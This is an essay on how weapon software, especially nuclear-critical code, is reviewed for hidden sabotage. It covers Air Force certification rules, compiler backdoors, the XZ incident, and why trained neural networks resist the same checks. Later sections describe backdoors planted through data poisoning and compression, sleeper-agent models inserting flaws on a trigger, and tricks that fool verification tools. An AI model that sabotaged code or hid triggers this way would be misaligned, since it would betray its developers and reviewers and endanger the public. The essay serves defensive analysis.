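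Sabotage could be hidden in unexplained numbers, and even honest weapon software contains odd-looking constants. The Air Force requires internal commands and states to be complex patterns of 1s and 0s, chosen so that two accidentally flipped bits can't turn one valid value into another. Each pattern must also be unique to one type of data, so a reviewer can collect all the patterns, ask what each one represents, and treat any number she can't explain as a reason to stop.

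Unexpected input could trigger hidden code, so the software must check every bit of each Critical Signal it receives and confirm that each field has a valid value. If a 128-bit message has only 100 valid forms, a tester can send all of them, and the checking code can reject the other $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. This leaves less to examine, but the team still has to read the checking code, and a sequence of valid messages could also be a trigger. In programmes that update their less critical software continuously, the critical software is not allowed to process any input from the updated parts.

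Language and coding rules make the software easier to check. New software should be in Ada, C or C++ and follow a recognised coding standard such as MISRA, which the car industry developed for C and C++. Assembly language, which is close to raw machine instructions and harder to read, needs special approval. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, must have a fixed limit. Commercial tools can check most of these rules automatically, which leaves reviewers more time for questions that need judgement.

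### Code from elsewhere

A developer may use open-source or commercial software only if its source code is available and the developer has reviewed all of it to the level that certification requires. Otherwise a saboteur could hide a malicious function in a widely used library that nobody has reviewed.

The manual makes an exception for commercial *real-time operating systems*, which divide the processor's time among tasks so that urgent ones finish by their deadlines. A developer need not analyse such a system down to its source code if it meets certain conditions. The product must have been on sale for at least five years, and its maker must have changed the core of its scheduler less than twice a year on average over that period. The maker must still fix defects and provide support. The system must also keep programs in separate partitions, so that one can't interfere with another.

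These are reasonable signs of quality, but they are a different kind of evidence from reading the code. A long record of reliable service shows that ordinary faults are rare. It is much weaker evidence against a function that waits for a trigger, because an unused trigger leaves no trace in the service record. The manual thus relies on reputation for the one piece of software that keeps the other programs separate.

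### Matching the file to the source

Reviewers read source code, but a weapon runs compiled code. A dishonest developer could show them clean source and deliver a file that he built from something else. The manual's answer is to have the review team build the program again:

1. The team obtains the compiler and other tools from their original suppliers. The developer provides only what the team needs to duplicate his set-up.
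2. The team compiles the source code that it has reviewed.
3. It compares its own file with the delivered one, bit for bit.

If the files match, the delivered program came from the source that the team read, or at least from source that compiles to the same instructions. The comparison works only if the same source always compiles to the same file, which explains some of the rules on languages. But the team and the developer use the same compiler, so a corrupt compiler would corrupt both files identically. The Air Force doesn't certify compilers, and it tries to reduce this danger by having developers buy them without revealing what they are for.

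Custom chips need a different comparison because reviewers cannot recompile a chip. The team must verify that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the source code that describes it. Checking whether two arbitrary circuits agree on every input is coNP-complete, as an earlier section explained, but here one circuit was made from the other by known steps, so engineers can usually match them piece by piece.

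Under the Department of the Air Force's (2023) companion manual for weapon systems as a whole, certification covers only the design, and the Safety Center does not have to check that a manufacturer made the parts to specification. The software review, by contrast, covers the copy that goes into the weapon. Only that certified version may go into service, and the system must use methods such as a cryptographic check at start-up to make sure it runs nothing else.

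Any change to nuclear critical software restarts the certification process, so the Air Force doesn't allow the frequent automatic updates that many companies send out for their software. It also certifies the software as a whole, because components that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

### Why the theorems do not get in the way

None of this contradicts the results on obfuscation and undecidability. Rice's theorem applies to a tool that must judge every program, and a certifier who can reject programs doesn't need such a tool. But the right to reject only helps if honest developers can write programs she can accept, which they can do by following the coding rules.

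The earlier program that compares a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored number shows the difference this makes, because no reader can efficiently determine whether its suspicious branch can ever run.

A reviewer doing a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) doesn't have to work out whether a branch can ever run, even if cryptography hides the answer. If it can't run, it is unused code, and if it can, the program performs a function that nobody authorised. Either way, the program breaks a rule.

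If the author obfuscates the program to hide the comparison as well, the reviewer can reject it as unintelligible. An honest developer loses little by this rule, since he can deliver the readable source instead.

Some legitimate code resembles a backdoor. The Air Force requires protection such as encryption or digital signatures when critical software travels outside the weapon system's control, so a legitimate program may contain checks that a reviewer can't pass without the key. She can still judge such a check by its purpose, as with the hash comparison in a login program.

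The theorems also don't establish how hard it is to understand a particular program whose author has tried to make it clear. The manual sets no limit on a program's length, but it makes the developer responsible for clarity. He has to trace each safety requirement through the design to the code and the tests. If a reviewer can't connect a function to a requirement, she can ask why it is there. This works only when an honest version of the program can be made clear, and it is far from obvious that this is possible for a trained network.

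### Where the rules bend

The manual uses "shall" for binding requirements, but only recommends, with "should", that source code be intelligible and that the software be rebuilt and compared bit for bit. A programme office that can't comply with a requirement can apply for a deviation, so a certifier may come under pressure to accept something she would prefer to reject, particularly if the weapon is already late.

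The manual also gives no figures on how often NSCCA teams have found sabotage, or on how well they find sabotage planted as a test. The TrojAI competitions did measure how well detectors found planted backdoors. The case for the Air Force's method depends on the reasoning behind its rules, which is strong for the hiding places the rules name.

The Department of Energy is responsible for the warheads and bombs themselves. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires staff and contractors to assess whether weapon systems, including components and code, "have been subverted or corrupted". It also calls for research into efficient ways to detect subversion, which suggests that the department doesn't consider the existing methods good enough.

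A companion order, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), states that "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed", though prevention must remain a primary goal. The order limits the probability of a premature nuclear explosion, before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Its main text sets no such limit for deliberate misuse, where an average failure rate would not be very informative.

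### Proof that a machine can check

Even a careful reviewer may get tired and misread a line or overlook a combination of conditions. The strongest alternative is a mathematical proof about the code that a computer checks step by step. The best-known software with such a proof is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. The Air Force accepts a commercial product's track record for that job.

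In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof about the seL4 kernel. They wrote a precise specification of everything the kernel may do and proved that its C code never does anything else. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proof. This guarantee is much stronger than the safety policies in Necula's proof-carrying code, which mostly limited which memory a program could touch. If somebody had added a branch to the C code that violated the specification on one 128-bit input, the proof would have failed, even if nobody knew the input.

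The kernel was small, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof, including its libraries, was about 200,000 lines long, or more than 20 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which about nine went into general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years.

Because the computer checks the proof, a reviewer doesn't have to trust the programmers or understand all 200,000 lines of it. She does have to read the specification, since the proof doesn't rule out a harmful function that the specification permits. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed most of the reliance on the compiler by automatically checking that the compiled kernel for one type of processor matched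 the C code.

The Air Force's manual does not require a proof of this kind. It lists test, demonstration, inspection and analysis as forms of verification, and a programme could presumably submit a proof as analysis. The work involved is a serious obstacle for large programs, especially since a change to the code can mean repairing the proof. A proof would be more practical for the single-purpose components that handle Critical Signals, where there is less to specify and where a mistake or a planted function would matter most.

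## Can readable source code still hide sabotage?

The Air Force's method can fail if a reviewer reads clear source code without noticing that it does something wrong, or if the machine runs a different program from the one she read.

### Innocent-looking code for warhead inspectors

The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write short, clear C code that looks trustworthy but secretly misbehaves. Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, runs it. In 2015 he set the problem with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

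*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) describes a task in which two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and each wants to know that the other is destroying real ones. A scan of a warhead's gamma rays would show this, because plutonium produces a pattern of peaks that other materials practically can't imitate. But the scan would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries therefore agree to use a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only "yes" or "no".

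Entrants wrote the comparison code, which had to work correctly in general but return "yes" for a fake under unusual conditions that the host country could arrange. Entries scored higher if they were short and readable, and if the flaw could pass as an honest mistake.

About a third of the contest's more than 40 entries exploited the same quirk of computer arithmetic. A calculation such as 0 divided by 0 produces a special value meaning "not a number", and a test of whether that value is below a threshold always gives "false". A program that rejects a warhead only when its similarity score is below the threshold will therefore accept one whose score is undefined. Most of these entries did badly, partly because C programmers are wary of any division without a check for zero. Michael Dunphy included a check, but he left out one character, so its warning never reached the rest of the program.

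Some entrants used triggers outside the scan, such as a change to the computer's clock or the number of available processors. Inspection experts told the judges that they couldn't rule out this kind of tampering, because of who would have physical custody of the machines.

Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines of code that used a standard method of comparing scans. One of the program's two main files stored each measurement in eight bytes, and the other read the same memory as four-byte numbers. As a result, the program compared only half of each scan and flattened the difference between strong and weak readings, so an object with very little fissile material could pass. Each file looks correct by itself, and Craver found nothing else suspicious in the code.

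The contest shows that 60 readable lines are enough to hide such a flaw. It doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss one, since the judges knew that every entry contained a flaw. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for this kind of inspection.

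A coding standard might have caught Åkesson's winning program. MISRA C, one of the standards that the Air Force accepts, requires a matching declaration to be visible wherever a programmer defines a function that other files use. The program broke that rule, so an automatic checker should have flagged it, though the warning would have looked minor. But a saboteur can also read MISRA C and would look for a flaw that it doesn't cover.

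Åkesson, in *Faking Fissile Material*, describes the aim as code that would pass a review and whose misbehaviour could plausibly be explained as a bug. Air Force reviewers can reject a program without proving intent, but that excuse would still help a saboteur. If reviewers think a flaw is accidental, they won't report it as sabotage, and the developer may correct it and keep working on the program.

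### How many flaws reviewers find

Controlled experiments show that careful readers miss many errors. In one of the early experiments, published in 1978, Glenford Myers gave a small program to 59 experienced professionals. Their individual results varied enormously, and the most effective arrangement was two people working separately and then pooling their findings. Myers wrote in his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* that group inspections typically find 30 to 70 per cent of the design and coding errors in a program.

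Security flaws are no easier to find. In a 2013 study, Anne Edmundson and colleagues paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better. In 2022 Larissa Braz and colleagues tested 150 developers and found that asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to notice a vulnerability. That result supports the Air Force's strictest reviews, in which the team is ordered to look for sabotage.

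Adding reviewers should also help. If each independently has a one-in-three chance of finding a given flaw, five reviewers will all miss it about 13% of the time and ten about 2% of the time. But different people miss a well-disguised flaw for the same reason, so ten reviewers may do little better than one.

The flaws in these experiments were also ordinary. A saboteur would pick a kind that reviewers tend to overlook, which should make detection rates worse. But weapon software reviewers have more time and better tools than the volunteers did, and the code they read most closely should be small. Nobody has published a figure that accounts for all of this.

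### What a coverage report leaves out

The Department of the Air Force calls statement coverage testing a "conclusive method" for proving that software contains no unused code. This is true in the narrow sense that a statement that has run has been used, but the testing is much weaker evidence that the program has no hidden function.

The loan program with the hash comparison approved the application in a separate statement, which no test would reach. Its author could instead write a single statement that approves an application if the lending rules allow it *or* the hash matches. This statement runs for every applicant, so the coverage report lists no untested statements.

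The aviation industry's standard, DO-178C, has a stricter requirement for the most critical aircraft software. Tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. No tester could make the hash match, so this requirement would expose the extra condition. It wouldn't expose Åkesson's flaw, because his program misreads the numbers in every scan without an extra condition.

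Full coverage also doesn't mean that every combination of choices has been tested. Suppose a program makes 40 either-or choices in sequence. Two tests can run every statement if one always takes the first option and the other always takes the second. But there are $2^{40}$ routes through the program, or about 1.1 trillion, and a trigger could be any one of them.

In 1987 Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared code reading with two kinds of testing, one of which required running every statement. The professional programmers in their experiment found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. Coverage is a useful check on whether a reviewer has overlooked a piece of code, but it can't replace reading.

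### A backdoor with no source code

Even a reviewer who understood every line would depend on the compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that doesn't appear in any source code.

1. **A program can reproduce itself.** It is possible to write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. The program can also carry any amount of extra text, which it copies too.
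2. **A compiler can retain something that its source no longer contains.** The C compiler is itself a C program, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its authors want to add a symbol for a certain character. They first have to write that character's numeric code into the source and compile it. After that they can replace the number with the new symbol, because the compiled version already contains the number and will pass it on.
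3. **A backdoor can persist in the same way.** Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this. He therefore added another change, which put both changes back whenever the compiler compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed both changes from the source.

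From then on, a reviewer could read the complete source of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Recompiling both would reproduce the backdoor, so the Air Force's check of rebuilding a program with the developer's compiler would not reveal it either.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he made a mistake that caused the compiler to grow by one byte every time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth, which a more careful attacker would have avoided, and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what it was.

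Thompson credited the idea for this attack to a 1974 Air Force study by Paul Karger and Roger Schell on the security of Multics, an early operating system.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect such a compiler, based on an idea he credits to Henry Spencer. The reviewer needs the suspect compiler, its source code, and an unrelated compiler for the same language.

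It isn't enough to compile the source with the unrelated compiler and compare the result with the suspect. Two compilers normally translate the same source into different machine instructions, so the files would differ even if both were honest. Wheeler's method gets round this by compiling twice. In the simplest case, where the suspect's makers built it with an earlier copy of itself, the steps are:

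1. Compile the suspect's source with the unrelated compiler. Call the result DRAFT. Its instructions differ from the suspect's, but it is a working compiler that follows the rules in the suspect's source.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with DRAFT. Call the result REBUILT. Because DRAFT follows the suspect's own rules for choosing instructions, REBUILT should contain exactly the instructions that an honest build would.
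3. Compare REBUILT with the suspect, bit for bit.

If $A$ is the suspect, $s$ its source, $T$ the unrelated compiler, and $c(s, T)$ the file that $T$ produces from $s$, the test is whether

$$c(s,\ c(s, T)) = A$$

A suspect compiler that matches its source passes the test. If it contains a trap that isn't in its source, the trap can't get into REBUILT, so the two files differ. If the suspect's makers built it with a different compiler, the reviewer uses that compiler's source in the first step.

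The test works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. The unrelated compiler can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as nothing in it affects this test. The attacker is at a disadvantage because the reviewer chooses the unrelated compiler after the attack is in place, and she can repeat the test with several compilers or write one herself. To avoid detection, he would have to corrupt all of them in advance.

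Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. Others have since used the method on the compiler in GNU Mes, a project that aims to rebuild a whole system from source. They got identical files on three Linux distributions, but Wheeler considers this only a limited gain in confidence because all three used versions of GCC. A later test with a different compiler produced the same file.

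A compiler that passes the test may still be malicious, because the test shows only that its source code accurately describes what it does. Someone still has to read that source code, and GCC has millions of lines of it.

### Buying without saying why

Since the Air Force doesn't certify compilers, it relies mainly on developers buying them without revealing what they will be used for. According to the manual, the tools should also be mature and come from a reputable supplier, and the Safety Center can ban a tool or supplier based on threat intelligence. The review team doesn't have to confirm that the tools were bought this way if a plan for managing supply risks covers them.

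Buying software anonymously is a good defence against an attacker who wants to give one customer a tampered copy. Wheeler describes such a case from 2019, when attackers changed one line in the programming tools at three or more games companies, so that the companies' own builds added malicious code to their products.

This helps less if the attacker corrupts every copy. Thompson's compiler inserted its backdoor whenever it met a certain pattern in the source, whoever was using it. In 2015 a counterfeit version of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps, by one security firm's estimate. Getting the tools from the original supplier, as the Air Force's reviewers must, would have prevented that. If the supplier's own version were corrupt, the attacker would still have to guess what weapon code looks like, and thousands of other customers might notice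 the corruption.

Wheeler's method would address the risks that blind buying doesn't, but the manual doesn't call for it. The rule that new software should be in Ada, C or C++ would make the method easier to apply, because unrelated compilers exist for all three. Getting the source code of a commercial compiler might be the harder part, though its maker could run the test or let a third party run it.

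For a small program, reviewers can also check the compiled file directly. The manual suggests translating it back into readable instructions where necessary, and Sewell and colleagues checked seL4's compiled file thoroughly with an automatic comparison. Wheeler considers direct checking impractical for a program the size of an industrial compiler.

None of these methods deals with a corrupt processor, and comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Researchers have demonstrated a chip backdoor that can be as small as a single logic gate and takes an unlikely sequence of events to trigger.

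### What was outside the reviewed source

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a data-compression package found on most Linux systems, and discovered a backdoor in its two latest releases.

Someone with a maintainer's authority put the script that activated the backdoor only in the archive prepared for distribution, not in the project's public source repository, where other programmers would normally read changes. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, which people don't read as code.

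A careful review of the repository's source code might therefore have found nothing. The Air Force's rebuild would have exposed the difference if the team had built the program only from files it had reviewed, including build scripts and test data. Freund found the backdoor only because it was slower than the original code.

### Effort and principle

With enough effort, reviewers can guard against a backdoor like the one in XZ by reading every file, including the test data, and insisting on building only from what they have read.

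A reviewer can check a compiler with another compiler and a compiled file with a separate tool, but she has to run all of them on a machine that somebody else made. More checks increase the number of things an attacker must corrupt without being noticed, but they never remove the need to trust something. The remaining trust is fairly easy to justify if the tools come from unrelated suppliers and she chooses them at the last moment.

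More human review makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw, but ruling one out takes a machine-checked proof like the one for seL4. In the warhead task, the proof's specification would have to define when two noisy scans match, which involves some judgement. But any sensible definition would use the whole scan, so an attempt to prove Åkesson's program correct would have failed.

An honest author can keep rewriting a small program until the proof succeeds. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a program as short as Åkesson's would need about 1,200 lines of proof.

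## What happens when weapon-software rules meet trained weights?

An honest programmer can rewrite a small program until reviewers understand it. Suppose instead that a contractor delivers a trained neural network as part of a nuclear weapon system, and a team reviews it using the Air Force's manual.

The manual doesn't mention neural networks, but it is reasonable to infer that its rules apply to them. The Department of the Air Force counts data files that affect a weapon system's operation as software, and a file of weights is data that determines what the system does. The department also applies its requirements generally to the product of "any technology involving automatic translation" from a design language to an operational format. A contractor could argue that training examples aren't a design language. But if weights fell outside the rules, anyone could move a forbidden function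 out of the code and into the weights. The current rewrite of the manual may settle the question. Segura reports that it should help the rules keep up with "emerging technology", but doesn't mention AI.

If the rules do apply, a network meets them like this:

| Rule | What a reviewer gets from ordinary code | What she gets from a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Source code should be intelligible | Text that a programmer wrote | A short program and a long list of numbers that nobody wrote |
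| No unused code | A list of statements that no test has run | An empty list after almost any test |
| Each safety requirement leads to the code that meets it | A reason for each function | One reason for all the weights, which is that they scored well in training |
| Components that start or pass on Critical Signals do one job | Small parts that she can read separately | Units that may each serve several unrelated jobs |
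| No global variables | A short list of ways that one part can affect another | Layers that mix the results of everything before them |
| The same source compiles to the same file | A bit-for-bit comparison | Different weights each time, unless the trainer took special care |
| No random execution in software that cancels a Critical Signal | The same steps for the same input | Answers that can vary with the hardware and its workload |

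### Clean code around unexplained numbers

The program that runs a neural network can easily pass review, because a reviewer could read every line without learning what the system is for. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published about 700 lines of C that run Meta's Llama 2 language models. The same code runs a 15-million-weight model that writes children's stories or a 7-billion-weight model that answers questions, depending on which weights file the user loads.

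Coverage testing fails for the same reason. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of several networks. The inputs ran all of the code but switched on at most about a third of the units, so the researchers proposed measuring the share of units that tests switch on. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test suites chosen to raise this share detected fewer defects, so this measure is a poor substitute for statement coverage.

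A reviewer could still treat a unit that never switches on as unused code and delete it. Kang Liu and colleagues tried this in 2018 on networks with planted backdoors. It often worked, because the backdoors used units that ordinary inputs left idle. They then built a backdoor that used the same units as the network's legitimate work, and deleting idle units no longer removed it. The loan program similarly combined its hidden condition and its lending rules in one statement.

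Units also do several jobs even when nobody has sabotaged the network. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Under the rule for components that handle Critical Signals, a developer would have to split up those jobs, even though nobody assigned them to the unit.

Tracing requirements to weights is harder still, and civil aviation has the same difficulty. *Incorporating Machine Learning Models into Safety-Critical Systems*, a page by the software vendor MathWorks, lists traceability and explainability among the major incompatibilities between machine learning and the standards for certifying airborne software. Researchers have made some progress in explaining how neural networks work. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which a language model reached particular answers,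 and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But an explanation of one answer doesn't cover the answers to other prompts, and a reviewer who asks why a weight is there needs an explanation that covers them all.

### Training the network again

For ordinary software, reviewers compile the source themselves and compare the result with the supplied file. The equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it with the same data, code and random numbers, but this usually produces different weights, even when everyone is honest.

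One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In the usual 64-bit format, a computer works out (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Each tiny difference then carries into the next training step, where it can grow.

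In 2020, Hung Viet Pham and colleagues repeated identical training runs. Variation from the software libraries and hardware alone changed a network's overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, and its accuracy on a single category by up to 52.4 points. A reviewer who retrains a network and gets a similar but not identical one has learned little about whether the original contains a backdoor, because a good backdoor doesn't noticeably change accuracy.

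A training run can be repeated exactly with more effort. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the trainer calculate with more digits than the final weights need, round the results, and record which way the close cases were rounded. An auditor who followed the record got identical weights on three different models of graphics processor, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a language model with 117 million. The auditor has to repeat the entire training run, which is affordable at that size but very expensive for the largest models.

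Even if the weights are identical, this proves only that the declared data and procedure produced them. The reviewer would then have to read the data. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor, which made it produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed between a model with 600 million weights and one with 13 billion, although the larger one had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training text. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 6,500 working years to read all of that text.

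She would also have to check the random numbers, because a trainer can hide a backdoor in them for the kinds of network that the undetectability theorems cover.

### The same weights on another machine

Reviewers also need to know that the weights behave the same in the weapon as in the laboratory. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times to a language model with 235 billion weights. They had set the model to always choose its most probable next word, which should have made the answers identical, but they got 80 different ones.

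The server processed requests in groups, and the size of each group changed the order of the additions. When the researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. A developer can therefore meet the rule against random execution, but only by controlling every layer of software the network runs on.

Hardware can also change a classifier's output. In 2021 Alexander Schlögl, Tobias Kupek and Rainer Böhme made images that a classifier labelled differently depending on which of four processor designs ran it. To a person, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. A saboteur might use such an input as a trigger that works in the weapon but not on the reviewers' computers. The Air Force's manual partly guards against this by requiring the final review to use hardware equivalent to the production version or a demonstrably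 equivalent emulation.

Many developers also compress a network before use by storing each weight with fewer digits. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can behave well before a standard compression step and maliciously after it. Reviewers would have to examine the compressed file, just as they have to check a compiled program as well as its source code.

### Proving a property of a network

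A reviewer who can't interpret a network may still be able to prove something about it. The best-known early example comes from a system that warns unmanned aircraft about possible collisions. Its designers had calculated the right advice for a huge number of situations, but the resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for the aircraft's equipment. They trained 45 small networks, which together took up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table.

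In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a program called Reluplex that could prove properties of these networks. A typical property has the form

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } X,\quad f(x) \text{ is in } Y$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ is a range of situations and $Y$ is the set of acceptable answers. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

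1. The program looks for an exception, meaning a situation in $X$ where the answer falls outside $Y$.
2. Each unit in these networks is a ReLU, so it either passes its total on or outputs 0. Once the program has fixed which of the two every unit does, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can tell whether they have a solution that is an exception.
3. Each network has 300 units, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids most of them by postponing the choice for each unit until it needs to make one.
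4. If no combination contains an exception, the property is proved for every situation in $X$, including those that nobody has tested.

Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks and found situations that violated others. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete in general, so any program that does this will probably fail on some networks.

The tools have improved a great deal since then. Researchers have held an annual competition for them since 2020. α,β-CROWN, which won every year from 2021 to 2024, calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's possible outputs. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. One of the competition's test problems uses an image classifier with 138 million weights.

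Those results are less general than the size of the networks suggests. For large networks, a proof usually covers only whether the answer stays the same under slight changes to one particular image. A hundred such proofs cover slight changes to a hundred images, and any other input can still contain a trigger.

A bank with a small loan network could ask for proof of a broader property, for example that changing only the last digits of the requested sum never changes the decision, except near a stated limit. A successful proof would rule out that kind of backdoor without anyone having to know the key. But the bank has to think of the property first, and a network with a backdoor triggered by the applicant's date of birth could still satisfy this one.

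In 2022 Long Pham and Jun Sun came closer to a general guarantee. Their program tries to prove that no fixed pattern up to a certain size, stamped on images, makes a classifier give a chosen answer at more than a given rate. It worked on small networks, but it doesn't cover other kinds of triggers.

If an author hides a digital signature check in a network, a reliable prover will never certify that the network has no exception, because one exists. It will never find the exception either, because that would require forging a signature, so it will run until someone stops it. A certifier could reject every network on which the prover doesn't finish, but that would also exclude many networks that have no hidden check and are too large for the tool.

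The proof must also describe the calculation the machine actually carries out, but most of these tools assume exact arithmetic or make rounding errors of their own. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited this to build a backdoor that a leading verification tool missed, and they conjectured that similar attacks exist. In 2024 Xingjian Zhou and colleagues tested verification tools on networks they had trained to contain known but well-hidden exceptions. They found bugs that made some leading tools certify a network wrongly.

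For nuclear weapon software, the hardest step may be writing down the property to verify. Nobody can specify "report a missile only if there is a missile" as a range of sensor readings. If someone could, there would be no need to train a network.

### Networks designed to be read

Some trained models are readable because they are small. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her group had submitted a model whose every step a borrower could follow to a 2018 competition on loan data, organised by the credit-scoring company FICO. The group found this model about as accurate as the best opaque models it could train.

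A model like that can be a few dozen lines of ordinary code, so the manual's rules fit it well. The review team could ask why each factor is there and whether its weight makes sense. This works best when the data already consists of meaningful quantities, such as income or debt, and much less well for images, sound and text.

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models readable by forcing nearly all their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the parts a model needs for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the right quotation mark. For that task, one unit detected quotation marks, another recorded whether the mark was single or double, and a later step copied this record to the end of the text. On average, the set of parts needed for a task was about 16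 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

One of these explanations was that a model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the text. The researchers predicted from this that the model would give the wrong depth for a long enough list, and it did. This is good evidence that they had understood that part of the model.

But the researchers had explained only selected tasks, and the reviewer of a weapon system needs to know about everything else the network can do. These models also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Checking even ten million weights, at one minute each, would take a reviewer about 83 working years.

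A network with few connections can still hide a function. Any logic circuit can be converted into a network with very few connections, so an obfuscated program could satisfy a limit on connections and remain unreadable. The limit helps only when the trainer wants reviewers to understand the network.

### Letting a model write the program

The manual's rules already cover ordinary code that a developer writes with a language model and submits for review. The reviewer reads the code, compiles it and traces each function to a requirement, and the weapon does not contain the model's weights.

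A model that writes code may sabotage it, as some sleeper agents did by inserting security flaws when the prompt gave a certain year. An NSCCA team already assumes that the developer might be a saboteur, so a dishonest model is no worse in principle than a dishonest programmer. The same rules restrict where either could hide a function.

Three problems remain:

- **Volume.** A model can write code much faster than people can review it. At 150 lines an hour, a common pace for careful inspection, 10,000 lines take one reviewer about 67 hours. The developer should ask for a short program, since 60 lines were enough to hide a flaw in the contest that Åkesson won.
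- **Secrecy.** A programmer who describes a weapon's requirements to a commercial model gives away the purpose that blind buying of compilers is meant to hide, unless the model runs on the developer's own computers.
- **Independence.** If the developer and the review team use the same model, one to write the code and the other to check it, a flaw that the model doesn't recognise could get past both. The same thing happens when both use a corrupt compiler.

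A language model could also help with proofs like the one for seL4, because the proof assistant checks every step no matter where it comes from.

None of this helps with a task that nobody knows how to program. A tool could convert an image classifier into C, but the result would be a simple calculation with millions of unexplained constants, no clearer than the weights.

### Keeping the network away from the signal

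Engineers can also design a system to stay safe whatever the network does. Aviation researchers do this because networks that control aircraft are "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023). Rowanhill and colleagues study *run-time assurance*, in which a separate component enforces certain safety properties even if nobody can fully verify the main controller.

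One common design corrects the network's commands as little as possible. Let $h(x)$ be a number that is positive when the aircraft's state $x$ is safe and 0 at the edge of safety. If the network asks for command $u_{\text{net}}$, the filter sends the command $u$ that solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -k\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$, and $k$ is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast the aircraft can approach the edge of the safe region, and the limit falls to zero at the edge. Suppose the aircraft must stay above 500 feet and $k$ is 0.1 per second. At 1,500 feet it may descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 600 feet only at 10. The filter leaves permitted commands unchanged. Reviewers have to verify the filter and its model of the aircraft, but they don't need to explain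 the network.

For nuclear weapons, the simplest filter is to keep the network disconnected from the critical software. A network that runs on a separate processor, cannot send messages to the critical software, and has no key to decrypt that software's signals has no impact on a Critical Signal as the manual defines it.

The manual describes a partition of this kind for programmes that update their less important software continuously. The critical software sends status reports on its own schedule, over a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, and never answers requests. A network on the receiving side could use the reports to predict when parts will need maintenance. A backdoor in that network could cause bad maintenance advice but couldn't arm a weapon.

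Blocking a signal can also be dangerous if the signal is a Safing Command. The manual suggests placing a small device between the main processor and the critical function. The processor must keep sending the device messages to show that it is working. If the messages stop, the device switches the critical function off, so a failure upstream leads to the safe state. Such a device is small enough to review completely.

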